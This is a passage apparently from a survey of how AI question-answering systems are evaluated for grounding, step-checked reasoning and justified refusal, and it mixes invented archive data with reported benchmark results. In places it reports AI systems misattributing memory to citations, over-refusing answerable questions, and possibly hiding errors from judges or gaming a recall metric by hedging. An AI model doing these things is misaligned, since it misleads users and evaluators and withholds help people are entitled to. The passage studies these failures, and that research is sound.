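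A second model, Gemma 4, made the query in all 512 of its first responses and never gave an ungrounded answer, so its repair rate is undefined rather than zero. Gemma may make the query only when it needs the evidence, or it may do so whenever it can. Bronder would have to give it tables with no missing values to find out which. The two setups also differed in prompt format, so the results do not isolate the difference between the models.

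The test is easy to apply here because the missing field has only a few legal values and a fixed rule gives the right answer for each. Most archives are less tidy. If a page is missing from a parish register, nobody can list everything it might have contained, so the evaluator has to judge which possibilities are realistic. The principle still helps keep that judgment separate from whether the answer is true.

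### When the grounds are an argument

When the answer to a mathematics problem has no source passage to support it, its grounds are the steps that lead to it, and an evaluator has to decide whether each step is legitimate. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that does this for arguments in ordinary language.

One language model proposes an answer. Another rewrites the argument as a series of states, each listing what has been established so far and what is still to be found. The first line of each state holds the answer, which starts out as unknown. Each step from one state to the next is justified by a cited theorem, definition or law, by a computation, or by a fact given in the problem. Separate judge models then check the steps, with different instructions for each type of justification, and another judge compares the opening state with the problem.

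The central rule is that the justification must account for every change between one state and the next. A computation can turn 2x + 3 = 7 into x = 2, but it can divide both sides of an equation by a quantity only if an earlier step has established that the quantity is not zero. In ordinary prose, an author can assume this without writing it down, and a reader may not notice. In Theoria's format, the assumption either appears in the new state without justification or is missing from a state that needs it. A competent judge should reject the step in either case, even if its conclusion is true.

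After a rejection, another model checks whether the objection is merely pedantic. The system may also add a standard convention as an explicit assumption, or try to repair the argument. If these measures fail, it declines to certify the answer.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level problems from a checked subset of Humanity's Last Exam. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the key. The model that proposed the answers could search the web and was right on 83.8% of all 185 problems. It was right on 58 of the 80 problems that Theoria declined, so the lack of a certificate is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Some sound reasoning is hard to express in the three types of step. On another test of graduate-level science, Theoria certified only 7 of 22 organic chemistry problems.

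The paper also gives a more favorable figure of 100%, which credits the nine mismatched answers as defensible. A panel of four language models later clearly favored Theoria's answer on two of the nine and the answer key's on one, and rated the other six ambiguous. Saldivar and Slivinski did not regrade the competing methods this way, so 91.4% is the figure to use in a comparison.

Those competing methods were holistic judges, language models that read a whole solution and give it a single confidence score. When Saldivar and Slivinski took the 105 answers that each judge scored highest, 92.4% and 93.3% were correct. These rates differ too little from Theoria's to mean much, but they don't suggest that checking each step selects more reliable answers. In another trial, without a fixed number of answers to certify, one of the judges accepted 148. Fourteen of these were wrong, compared with nine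 of Theoria's, but the judge also accepted 38 more correct answers than Theoria did.

Theoria did better when the experimenters planted the errors. They generated 95 proofs in 15 subjects, each with one deliberate mistake, and had the same model, GPT-5.5, check them step by step and as a whole. Checking step by step caught 94.7% of the mistakes, compared with 83.2% for checking each proof as a whole.

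| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by Theoria's judges | Caught by the holistic judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

Hidden premises account for nine of the eleven additional detections, and fabricated citations account for the other two. The format explains this pattern, because a wrong number is visible in either a paragraph or a list of states, but a hidden premise is visible only if the format requires it to be stated. The advantage may have disappeared on the exam problems because the solver made other kinds of mistakes there. The planted errors also were not written specifically to deceive Theoria's judges, so a system trained to get past those judges might hide its mistakes better.

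Checking each step can miss some errors. If the opening state turns "at most" into "at least", every later step can be valid and still lead to the answer to a different question. The judge of the opening state may detect this, but it can miss subtle misreadings. A term's meaning can also change gradually over several steps that each look acceptable.

Reasoning from documents can fail in a similar way. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly found that *Moonstruck*'s director was born in 1926 and *Please Give*'s in 1960, and concluded that *Moonstruck*'s director was born first. It then answered "Please Give", which did not follow from its reasoning even though the evidence supported every step.

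Chu and colleagues had people examine 2,598 responses from three models. In 145, every step had support, but the reasoning either did not answer the question or did not lead to the submitted answer. The model pursued the wrong target in 51 of these cases and stopped too early in 25. In the other 69, as in the film example, it established the right answer but submitted a different one. In another 371 responses, the reasoning addressed the question and led to the submitted answer but included an unsupported step.

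### What automatic judges of support miss

People can check a few hundred assertions against their sources, but larger tests rely on programs. The two common choices are an entailment model, which classifies one text as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards another, and a general language model instructed to act as a judge.

Conventional support checkers compare claims with evidence, so they are poor at finding other kinds of error. Chu and colleagues tested three, each set to wrongly flag at most 5% of sound responses. The best caught 11% of the 145 responses whose steps were supported but whose reasoning was flawed. A judge that compared the reasoning with the question, without seeing the evidence, caught 67% of the cases where the reasoning had the wrong target. One that compared the reasoning with the final answer caught 57% of the cases where the two disagreed.

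Whether an assertion counts as grounded also depends on how a program combines its scores. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), an entailment model recognized only 5% of 1,025 scientific claims that lacked enough evidence either way. The program scored each sentence separately and then compared only the scores for support and contradiction. For most of the claims it got wrong, the model had put over 90% of its weight on "neutral", but the program based its verdict on the small remainder. Such a program would treat many ungrounded assertions as supported and many others as refuted.

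A checker that needs a single passage to support the whole claim will reject claims that are entailed only by several passages together. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that evidence is often spread out in this way. In one dataset of climate claims, a claim typically needs two to five passages. Entailment scores can also fail to track the errors that matter most. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found practically no correlation between the average entailment score and human ratings of unsupported claims in summaries of clinical trials.

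Language models agree with people more often, but the rate depends on the material and the instructions. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 submissions to a research competition. They gave the same label 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch and 72% when the assessors edited existing labels. Most disagreements concerned partial support. An independent reviewer of the disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor, so some of the disagreements came from the assessors' errors.

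Model judges can be too lenient or too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims and agreed with a model judge on 69% of them. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researchers did not consider fully supported. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested clinical claims backed by word-for-word quotations, the judge agreed with two annotators on 91.4% and 88.6% of 70 cases and was stricter than the annotator in every disagreement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), agreement between three model judges and two annotators ranged from 80.4% to 95.0%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

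Overstatement is a frequent source of borderline cases. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) sorted 1,049 grounding failures by AI meeting assistants. The largest group, at 27%, consisted of confident paraphrases of ambiguous remarks, and another 13% presented a decision as more final than it was. In such cases the transcript contains something close to the claim, and a judge has to decide whether it is close enough. An archive assistant overstates in the same way if it turns "the mill is thought to have closed about 1887" into "the mill closed in 1887".

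Adding more model judges may not help, because a majority vote will preserve any bias the judges share. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, three model judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with people.

An archive that wants to use an automatic judge therefore has to test it on its own documents and, as with an answer key, check what it accepts as well as what it rejects. Suppose a judge accepted all 106 of the assistant's grounded assertions but also 10 of the 38 ungrounded ones. It would report that 116 of the 144 assertions, or 81%, were grounded, when the true figure is 74%. An archivist who reviewed only the 28 rejected assertions would find every rejection correct and might conclude that the judge made no mistakes.

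## How far grounding predicts correctness

Grounding strongly predicts correctness in the archive example, where the assistant is right in 102 of its 106 grounded assertions (96%) but only 16 of its 38 ungrounded ones (42%). Among real systems, this gap ranges from about 60 percentage points to zero, so a grounding score can't replace an accuracy score unless someone has measured both on the same answers.

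| Archive assistant (invented data) | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 102: the transcript is accurate and the assistant reports it faithfully | 4: the transcript contains a copying mistake, which the assistant repeats |
| Ungrounded | 16: the model recalls the answer from training or guesses it | 22: the recollection or guess is false, or the assistant misreads a transcript |

### How each combination arises

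Faulty sources are the simplest cause of answers that are grounded and wrong. A document may contain copying mistakes, or it may have gone out of date, as a list of opening hours can. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists stale and incomplete documents among the reasons retrieving evidence doesn't guarantee good grounds.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, deliberately produced answers that were grounded but wrong. They took questions that a model had answered with a date from its retrieved passages, replaced that date throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. Llama-3.1-8B gave the false date in 376 of the 446 cases with a clear outcome and the original date in the other 70. If the original dates were true, the 376 grounded answers were all wrong and the 70 ungrounded ones were all right. How well grounding predicts correctness therefore depends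 first on whether the sources are accurate.

An accurate source can also support a wrong answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* that an answer may omit some of the items a question asks for, even if the evidence supports every item it includes. The system may also misread the question. Suppose a reader asks when the mill opened and the assistant replies "1887", the year it closed. A judge who only looks for 1887 in the ledger would call the reply grounded. The judge could catch the error by first expanding the reply into a complete statement, as Rashkin and colleagues require.

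Correct answers without grounds often come from training. In an example from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a model receives a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*, and correctly names him as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. A model may also guess from what is usual. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) revealed pictures one layer at a time to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For roughly three in ten correct answers, the model gave the answer before the layer that supported it appeared. The scenes were natural enough that guesses based on their usual contents were often right. Other correct answers are pure luck, as in Bronder's paired worlds.

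Answering from memory or guessing also produces the answers that are ungrounded and wrong. Models can also make mistakes when they read documents. *IRB* (2026) examined questions that a model could answer without documents and for which the search had also found the right evidence. No model answered all of these correctly.

### Results from real systems

*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap. Its benchmark, RetailBridge, has 1,680 questions about a simulated retailer's products, orders, reviews and customer inquiries. Ten language models answered each question by searching the records, often in several steps. One judge model compared the 16,800 answers with the answer key. Another, which did not see the key, checked whether the retrieved records supported every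 claim in each answer.

| RetailBridge answers | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supported | 7,057 | 4,145 | 63% |
| Unsupported | 148 | 5,450 | 3% |

Almost all unsupported answers were wrong, but many supported answers were wrong too, and these made up a quarter of all answers. Faulty records can't explain them, because the answer key came from the same records. The structure of the questions is a likelier cause. One question asks for the average review rating of the seller who promoted a certain brand of mixed vegetables. A model could pick the wrong seller and still report that seller's rating accurately. Another question has 14 sellers as its answer, so a list of 13 would be wrong even if the records supported every name. The study also has no separate category for refusals, so some of the wrong answers may be statements that the records held nothing relevant.

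A much smaller test found no such gap. *LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets questions that require a system to find the right scientific papers, locate the evidence in them and answer. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) built a system for this task and used a language model to check whether the text of the cited pages supported each answer. On multiple-choice questions, 22 of 25 supported answers and 15 of 16 unsupported ones were correct. Supported answers did slightly better when the system had to write the answer itself, with 8 of 14 correct against 5 of 12. Scoring for written answers required an exact match, so it may have marked some correct ones wrong.

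Chauhan also calculated the effect of a grounding gate, a rule that withholds every answer judged ungrounded. Multiple-choice accuracy would fall from 0.902 (37 of 41) to 0.537 (22 of 41), because the benchmark scores a blank as an error. The gate would withhold 15 correct answers, which would lose their points, and one wrong answer, which would score zero either way. In the archive, the same rule would reduce correct answers from 118 to 102 and wrong ones from 26 to 4, but accuracy would reflect only the drop in correct answers.

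Li and colleagues tested four systems that answer questions about long conversations using stored memories. They audited the answers to 240 questions and called an answer fully grounded only if the conversation supported every factual claim in it. For their own system, QEMem, they estimate that 73.2% of answers were correct and fully grounded, 17.9% were correct but not fully grounded, and 4.5% were fully grounded but wrong. Excluding refusals, about 94% of QEMem's fully grounded answers were correct, compared with 83% of the rest. For the other three systems, about 89% of fully grounded answers were correct, compared with between 69% and 77% of the rest. These rates assume that no refusal counted as correct.

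The last column of the next table reverses the question and gives the share of correct answers that were grounded.

| Answers | Correct, if grounded | Correct, if ungrounded | Grounded, if correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Archive assistant (invented data) | 96% | 42% | 86% |
| Choi and colleagues, ten models | 63% | 3% | 98% |
| Chauhan, multiple choice | 88% | 94% | 59% |
| Chauhan, written answers | 57% | 42% | 62% |
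| Li and colleagues, QEMem | 94% | 83% | 80% |

On RetailBridge, a correct answer is very good evidence of grounding, but grounding is only moderate evidence that an answer is correct. An evaluator could use these models' accuracy to estimate how many of their correct answers had support, but could not estimate their accuracy from their rate of support.

### Why the results differ

Prior knowledge probably explains part of the difference. The retailer's records come from a simulation, so no model could have learned a seller's revenue in training, and few could guess a figure such as $11,296.83. Retrieval was almost the only way to get a right answer. Chauhan's questions concern machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025, which a model may well have seen in training. Random guessing among four options would get about 4 of the 16 unsupported answers right, so luck alone does not explain why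 15 were correct.

The benchmark's larger question collection offers less evidence of recall than it seems to. Liu and colleagues had three models answer without the papers and kept the questions that at most one model got right. Exactly one model was right on 38.1% of the questions kept. If three models guess at random among four options, exactly one is right as often as none is (27/64 each). Guessing alone would therefore produce one correct answer on half of the four-option questions kept, and 61% of the collection is multiple choice. The filter would also have removed the questions the models knew best.

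The judges also had different evidence. Choi and colleagues' judge had everything the system had retrieved. Chauhan's judge had only the extracted text of the cited pages, while the system could read nearly every paper in full and had transcriptions of tables and figures made from page images. The judge would count a correct answer as unsupported if it was based on an uncited page, or on a figure whose values were missing from the text. Some of the 15 answers may therefore have been well supported by evidence the judge didn't have. Li and colleagues' judge searched the original conversation, including passages the system might never have retrieved, so it could count even a guess as grounded if the conversation happened to support it.

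Longer answers are less likely to be fully grounded because they contain more claims that could fail. NEMORI, one of the systems in Li and colleagues' comparison, made an average of 4.9 claims per answer, and the evidence supported 91% of its claims. If claims failed independently, about 64% of its answers would be fully grounded, close to the reported 62%. SimpleMem made 2.4 claims per answer with 93% support, so the same calculation predicts 85%, compared with a reported 82%. Many of the extra claims were explanations. If an assistant names the right restaurant but adds the wrong month for the visit, its answer is correct but not fully grounded. This helps explain why "ungrounded" answers in that study were so often right. The judge also made mistakes, and when the researchers inspected 29 disputed cases by hand, they found nine wrong verdicts.

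Chauhan's sample is too small to show that unsupported answers are more reliable than supported ones, or even equally reliable. The system got only four of the 41 multiple-choice questions wrong. If those errors had fallen at random, at most one would have landed among the 16 unsupported answers about half the time. For the written answers, chance alone would favor the supported group by at least the observed margin about a third of the time. Chauhan reports that grounding did not predict correctness on these questions, and the data support no stronger claim. RetailBridge avoids this problem because its 60-point gap rests on thousands of answers in each group.

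### Whether correct but ungrounded answers deserve credit

Evaluators disagree about how to score correct but ungrounded answers, such as the archive assistant's 16. Liu and colleagues' strictest score gives them no credit, because it requires the right papers, evidence and answer together. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far answers rest on a database of linked facts. It gives answers from memory a weight of zero and answers that combine memory with the database a weight of one half.

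One argument for strictness is that users can check a grounded answer against its source. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* applies this argument even to the reply about *Romeo and Juliet*, and adds that the model's memory may be wrong the next time. The argument is stronger when the reader doesn't already know the answer, and a citation can mislead that reader into thinking a document supports the answer when none does. In the experiment with altered dates, the four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, although none of the passages still contained the original date. An automatic entailment check did no better than chance at separating these claims from those that followed the passages.

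Another argument is that a system can't reliably repeat a lucky answer. Chauhan describes a question about an equation that was missing from the extracted text of its paper. As the prompts changed during development, the system answered correctly, then incorrectly, then correctly again, so its score on that question depended on the version of the prompt.

The argument for crediting correct but ungrounded answers is that they can come from reliable recall rather than luck. A historian who knows from long study when the mill closed has good reason to give the year, even without the ledger at hand. Tests such as SimpleQA reward the same ability in a model. Recall can also correct errors in the sources, as in six of the archive assistant's ungrounded answers, which are right because they contradict faulty transcripts. A score based on grounding alone would rank those six below the four answers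 that repeat copying mistakes.

Abbas and colleagues found some evidence that models can use memory in this way. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false date from the passages and the date from its memory, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B answered with the date from its memory in 5% of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Its memory was a weak safeguard, since it still accepted most dates that were more than a century off.

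The argument from recall holds only where recall is reliable, which varies by subject. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Mallen and colleagues that models' memory is good enough for popular entities but fails for rare ones. Questions to a county archive often concern obscure people and places. The assistant answered 24 questions that the transcripts could not settle, and got only 10 right. Whatever produced those answers was too unreliable to count as a ground. A system that got 15 out of 16 right over a large sample would have a much better claim to having one.

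An evaluator can therefore settle part of this dispute by taking away the documents, asking questions of the same kind and measuring how often the model is right. A high score would give readers a reason to believe the model's unsupported answers in general, but they still could not check any particular one. That may be enough to settle a bet about *Romeo and Juliet*, but it won't help a genealogist who has to cite a parish register.

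An assistant can also tell the reader whether its answer comes from the documents or from memory. "The transcripts give no date, but I recall 1887" is still an ungrounded assertion, but it doesn't present a memory as documentary evidence. If evaluators give every ungrounded answer zero, this reply scores no higher than "1887" with an irrelevant citation. They would need to penalize such citations separately to reward the assistant for disclosing its source.

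## When a refusal is justified

Evaluators use two standards to decide whether a system was right to refuse a question. Under the *evidence standard*, a refusal is justified if the available grounds do not settle the question. Under the *competence standard*, it is justified if the system would probably have answered wrongly. The evidence standard gives the same verdict for every system with the same documents, but under the competence standard, refusing the same question may be justified for a weak model and unjustified for a strong one. "Justified" on its own still refers to the evidence standard.

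The standards conflict whenever a system would answer a question incorrectly even though its documents contain the answer, or correctly even though they don't. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that leading models of the time answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the documents were insufficient. Refusing in any of the cases they answered correctly would have met the evidence standard but denied the user a correct answer.

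### Four difficult questions

The table applies both standards to refusals of four invented questions to the archive.

| Question and circumstances | Evidence standard | Competence standard |
|---|---|---|
| "How many looms did the mill have in 1870?" A transcript gives the number, in a kind of table that the assistant usually misreads. | Not justified | Justified |
| "When did the mill reopen after the fire?" The records show that there was no fire. | Justified | Justified |
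| "When was John Carter baptized?" The registers list three John Carters. | Justified | Depends on how often the assistant would pick the right man |
| "How many people watched the mill close?" Nobody counted them. | Justified | Probably justified, but nobody can check a guess |

The question about looms shows a weakness in each standard. The refusal is unjustified under the evidence standard, although the assistant's answer would probably have misled the reader. It is justified under the competence standard, but so is every refusal by a system that cannot read at all. A high score on the competence standard alone therefore doesn't show that a system is useful.

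Refusing to date the reopening is justified under both standards, since no date has support and any date would be wrong. But a bare refusal would leave the reader believing there was a fire. "There was no fire" is a better reply, though the records have to support it. Such a correction still withholds the date, and the main refusal benchmarks count it as a refusal. Joren and colleagues avoided the problem in one of their datasets by leaving out the false-premise questions.

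Evaluators disagree about how to treat ambiguous questions. Joren and colleagues give the example of asking what sport Mia plays when the documents mention a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They call the documents sufficient because the documents answer the question for either Mia. In RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues' test of altered questions and passages, the correct response is a refusal when an ambiguity rules out a single definite answer. An assistant that gave both sports, each with the right Mia, would serve the user well, but an evaluator has to decide beforehand whether to count that reply as an assertion or a refusal.

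Under the competence standard, a guess can be better than a refusal even when nobody knows the fact. Suppose a reader asks whether the miller ever met Charles Dickens, and no record bears on the question. Most millers never met him, so "no" would probably be right. Under the evidence standard, a refusal is still justified because the records do not entail either answer.

### How evaluators label questions and refusals

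To apply the evidence standard, an evaluator must decide whether the documents settle each question. Joren and colleagues call documents sufficient if they contain everything needed for a definitive answer. The evaluator checks this without an answer key, looking only at whether the documents support some answer of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks for a birthplace. That answer may be false, for example because a transcript contains a copying mistake. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory documents are insufficient.

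A small detail can change whether the documents are sufficient to answer a question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The documents become sufficient if they add that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Joren and colleagues tested automatic judges on 115 cases that people had labeled. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. A simpler program that searched the documents for the answer key's answer matched 81%. That search can fail when the documents mention the answer without supporting it, or when they support a different answer. Even a judge with 93% accuracy would mislabel about 14 of the archive's 200 questions, which matters when only 20 of the assistant's refusals are unjustified.

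Evaluators can avoid some of these judgments by starting with a question that the evidence settles and then removing the evidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this with three sets of mathematics and science problems. It selected problems that give background before the final question and paired each with a copy that omits the background. A system should answer the original and refuse the copy. The copy's label could still be wrong if the remaining text settles the question. A model might also recognize a published problem and recall the missing numbers, and then the two standards would disagree about the copy.

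In multiple-choice tests, the experimenter can delete the correct option instead. If the original question had only one right option, every remaining option is wrong, so a refusal is justified under both standards.

The competence standard needs a different test because a refusal leaves no answer to grade. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses two passes. The model may refuse in one and must answer in the other, so the evaluator can grade the answers it would have given to the questions it refused. This method works only with models that follow both instructions. It also needs many questions, since the paper found that refusal behavior gives a weaker signal than the rate of correct answers. A forced answer may be right by luck, so sampling several answers to each question, as Yang and colleagues did, gives a better estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong.

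### Precision, recall and F1

*Refusal precision* is the share of refusals that are justified. *Refusal recall* is the share of questions calling for a refusal that the system refused. A system can get perfect recall by refusing everything, or high precision by refusing only the most obvious cases. Evaluators often combine precision P and recall R into their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

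The same measures apply to the decision to answer. In the archive example, the documents contain enough information to answer 140 questions, and the assistant answered 120 of them.

| Measure (invented data) | Refusing when documents do not suffice | Answering when documents suffice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 36/56 = 0.64 | 120/144 = 0.83 |
| Recall | 36/60 = 0.60 | 120/140 = 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

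Trust-Score, a composite measure of grounding, averages the two F1 scores. Neither F1 score depends on whether the answers are correct. In the right-hand column, 12 of the 120 answers counted as successes are wrong.

F1 also depends on the mix of questions. If the archive test had only 20 questions that the documents could not settle, the assistant's refusal F1 would fall from 0.62 to 0.46, even if it refused answerable and unanswerable questions at the same rates as before. A larger share of unanswerable questions raises F1. In the single-document version of RefusalBench, 1,064 of the 1,600 cases call for a refusal, so a program that refused everything would have an F1 of 0.80. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those rates imply an F1 of no more than about 0.85, barely better than refusing everything.

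Now suppose the archivist forces the assistant to answer the 20 questions it refused even though the documents were sufficient, and only nine of the answers are right. The evidence-standard scores stay the same, because neither the documents nor the original refusals have changed. Under the competence standard, at least 11 of the 20 refusals look justified. All 20 look justified if the assistant had no way to tell which answers would be right, because each answer then had only a 45% chance of being right. But a sample of 20 is too small to show that the true chance is below one half.

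If the manager saw only the 20 unjustified refusals, she might adjust the assistant to answer all such questions. Its correct answers would then rise from 118 to 127 and its wrong answers from 26 to 37. Its refusal precision would rise from 0.64 to 1, its refusal F1 from 0.62 to 0.75, and its answering F1 from 0.85 to 0.92. But the share of its answers that are wrong would rise from 18% to 23%, and its net score, which is correct answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, would fall from 46 to 45. The archive would do better to improve how the assistant reads transcripts than to make it less cautious.

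To apply the competence standard to all 56 refusals, the archivist would also have to make the assistant answer the other 36 questions. If it answered these correctly at the same rate as the 24 questions it chose to answer without sufficient documents, 15 answers would be right. The two standards would then disagree on 26 of the 56 refusals, made up of the 11 wrong answers among the first 20 and these 15 right ones.

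### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave the user's intent unclear, lack essential information or concern facts that may have changed since the model's training. In one example, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The benchmark also includes questions that a model should answer.

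Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models. Refusal recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Training models to reason at length made refusals rarer where they were needed. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and refusal recall was 24% lower on average. It declined even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models gave more correct answers. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy further, but its refusal recall stayed level or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. The researchers suspect that training on problems with checkable answers encourages this. In a series of checkpoints from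 another model, refusal recall fell after that stage of training.

More reasoning does not always have this effect. When Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning, its refusal accuracy on their test improved by less than one percentage point. They changed the reasoning length but not the model's training, so their result doesn't contradict the comparison between differently trained models.

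AbstentionBench defines refusal broadly enough to include responses that express uncertainty or add caveats. An automatic judge applies this definition, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. A hedged assertion such as "Probably 1887" could count as a refusal, so a model can improve its recall on this benchmark by hedging more.

The researchers concentrated on recall because they found that precision was generally high, but it is not high for every model and sample. Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.66 but a precision of only 0.54 on about 2,100 questions from the version of *AbstentionBench* in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests. This means that it should have answered nearly half of the questions it refused.

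In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three models from late 2025 on one dataset for each of the six types of question. Each cell of the table gives recall, then precision.

| Type of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No known answer | 100% / 89% | 96% / 92% | 83% / 86% |
| Unclear intent | 100% / 79% | 84% / 88% | 96% / 98% |
| Missing information (mathematics) | 62% / 100% | 68% / 100% | 62% / 100% |
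| False premise | 56% / 83% | 59% / 74% | 67% / 88% |
| Matter of opinion | 86% / 100% | 93% / 93% | 100% / 100% |
| Answer may have changed | 73% / 77% | 36% / 77% | 20% / 100% |

All three models refused most questions with no known answer, but they answered about a third of the mathematics problems that lacked necessary information. They did no better on questions with false premises. The samples seem to have been small, since the recall figures for matters of opinion exactly match 12, 13 and 14 refusals out of 14. The differences between models on those questions may therefore be due to chance.

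The low recall on answers that may have changed is hard to interpret. The benchmark labels these questions by comparing two lists of answers, which by default date from October and December 2024. If Pan and colleagues kept those lists, a model with more recent training data could correctly give the new answer, but the benchmark would count this as a missed refusal. Gemini 3 had the lowest recall on this dataset but also the highest accuracy on the questions with reference answers. Whether a model should refuse these questions depends on how recent its training data is, so the labels have to be updated for each new model.

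### Medical questions with no right option

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQAbstain, a benchmark built from standard multiple-choice medical questions. It removes the correct answer from each question and adds the option "I abstain", which the instructions present as a safety decision with clinical consequences. Leading models rarely chose it, even when they saw only the options and not the question. A model has no grounds for picking a diagnosis without seeing the question, so misjudging a difficult case can't explain those answers.

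In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) ran a similar test. They removed the correct option from half of the questions in two medical sets and told five models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. On the altered questions, the models still chose an option 53% to 82% of the time. On MedQA, which has questions in the style of US licensing exams, the rate was 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 64% for GPT-5.4 and 81% for Claude Opus 4.7.

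A prompt that stressed safety lowered the average rate of wrong choices from about 70% to 48% on both sets. On the intact questions, which had a right option, four of the models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy. Grok 3 had the largest drop in wrong choices, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it also lost more accuracy on the intact questions. A test without those questions would have shown only the improvement.

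The format of a test also affects how often models refuse. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that adding an explicit option to abstain made models more cautious, and that this had a much larger effect than altering the questions. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, is separate from MedQAbstain despite the similar name. Their finding is compatible with the MedQAbstain results, since an option can make refusals more common and still leave them rare. Because the option affects how often models refuse, refusal rates from tests with and without it are not comparable.

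Because patients' questions do not come with answer options, Handler and colleagues also tested 861 written health questions, some of which physicians had judged to need more context. The models gave premature guidance on 73% to 96% of these underspecified questions when they contained no signs of danger, but on only 5% to 36% when they suggested an emergency. Handler and colleagues conclude that the models respond to explicit danger more reliably than to missing information. The result depends partly on what counts as premature, though. When one patient described hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before recommending a medical visit. The reply met few of the physicians' criteria, but a list of possible causes commits the system to less than a diagnosis does.

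### Whether the stated reason names the real gap

If a system refuses a genealogist's question by saying "The 1841 register is missing two pages," the genealogist learns where the search ended and what to look for next. They learn neither from "I don't have enough information," but an evaluator who only counts refusals would give both replies the same score.

In RefusalBench, each tested model had to answer or return a code for one of six kinds of defect, and a refusal counted as accurate only if the code was right. The benchmark has 176 ways of introducing these defects, at three levels of severity. Four language models wrote the altered cases, and a case entered the test only if all four approved it. An expert who checked samples accepted 93% of the single-document cases and 88% of the multi-document cases.

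Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy with a single document, at 73.0%. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 36.1%. Muhamed and colleagues published the final version of the study in March 2026, but the models they tested are now more than a year old. The accuracy scores count both failures to refuse and refusals for the wrong reason as errors. The next table separates the two for the single-document test, averaged across models.

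| Actual defect | Answered anyway | Refused, right reason | Refused, reason given as "missing information" | Refused, other wrong reason |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ambiguity | 50% | 31% | 13% | 6% |
| Contradiction | 12% | 83% | 2% | 3% |
| Missing information | 12% | 88% | (right reason) | under 1% |
| False premise | 4% | 53% | 40% | 2% |
| Wrong level of detail | 6% | 8% | 82% | 5% |
| Opinion or prediction | 10% | 50% | 36% | 6% |

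The models refused 94% of the questions that asked for the wrong level of detail, but they gave the expected reason for only 8%, usually reporting missing information instead. Muhamed and colleagues take this as a sign of shallow understanding, but the categories also overlap. A passage that gives two salaries instead of a city's average income does lack information, so a fairer test might accept either reason. Reporting missing information is not adequate when a question has a false premise, because a reader who learns only that the revenue of the "Mars division" is missing may keep looking for it.

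Overlapping categories explain much less of the poor results with several documents, because in that setting the models often failed to refuse at all. They answered 57% of the questions that lacked necessary information and 44% of those with contradictory documents.

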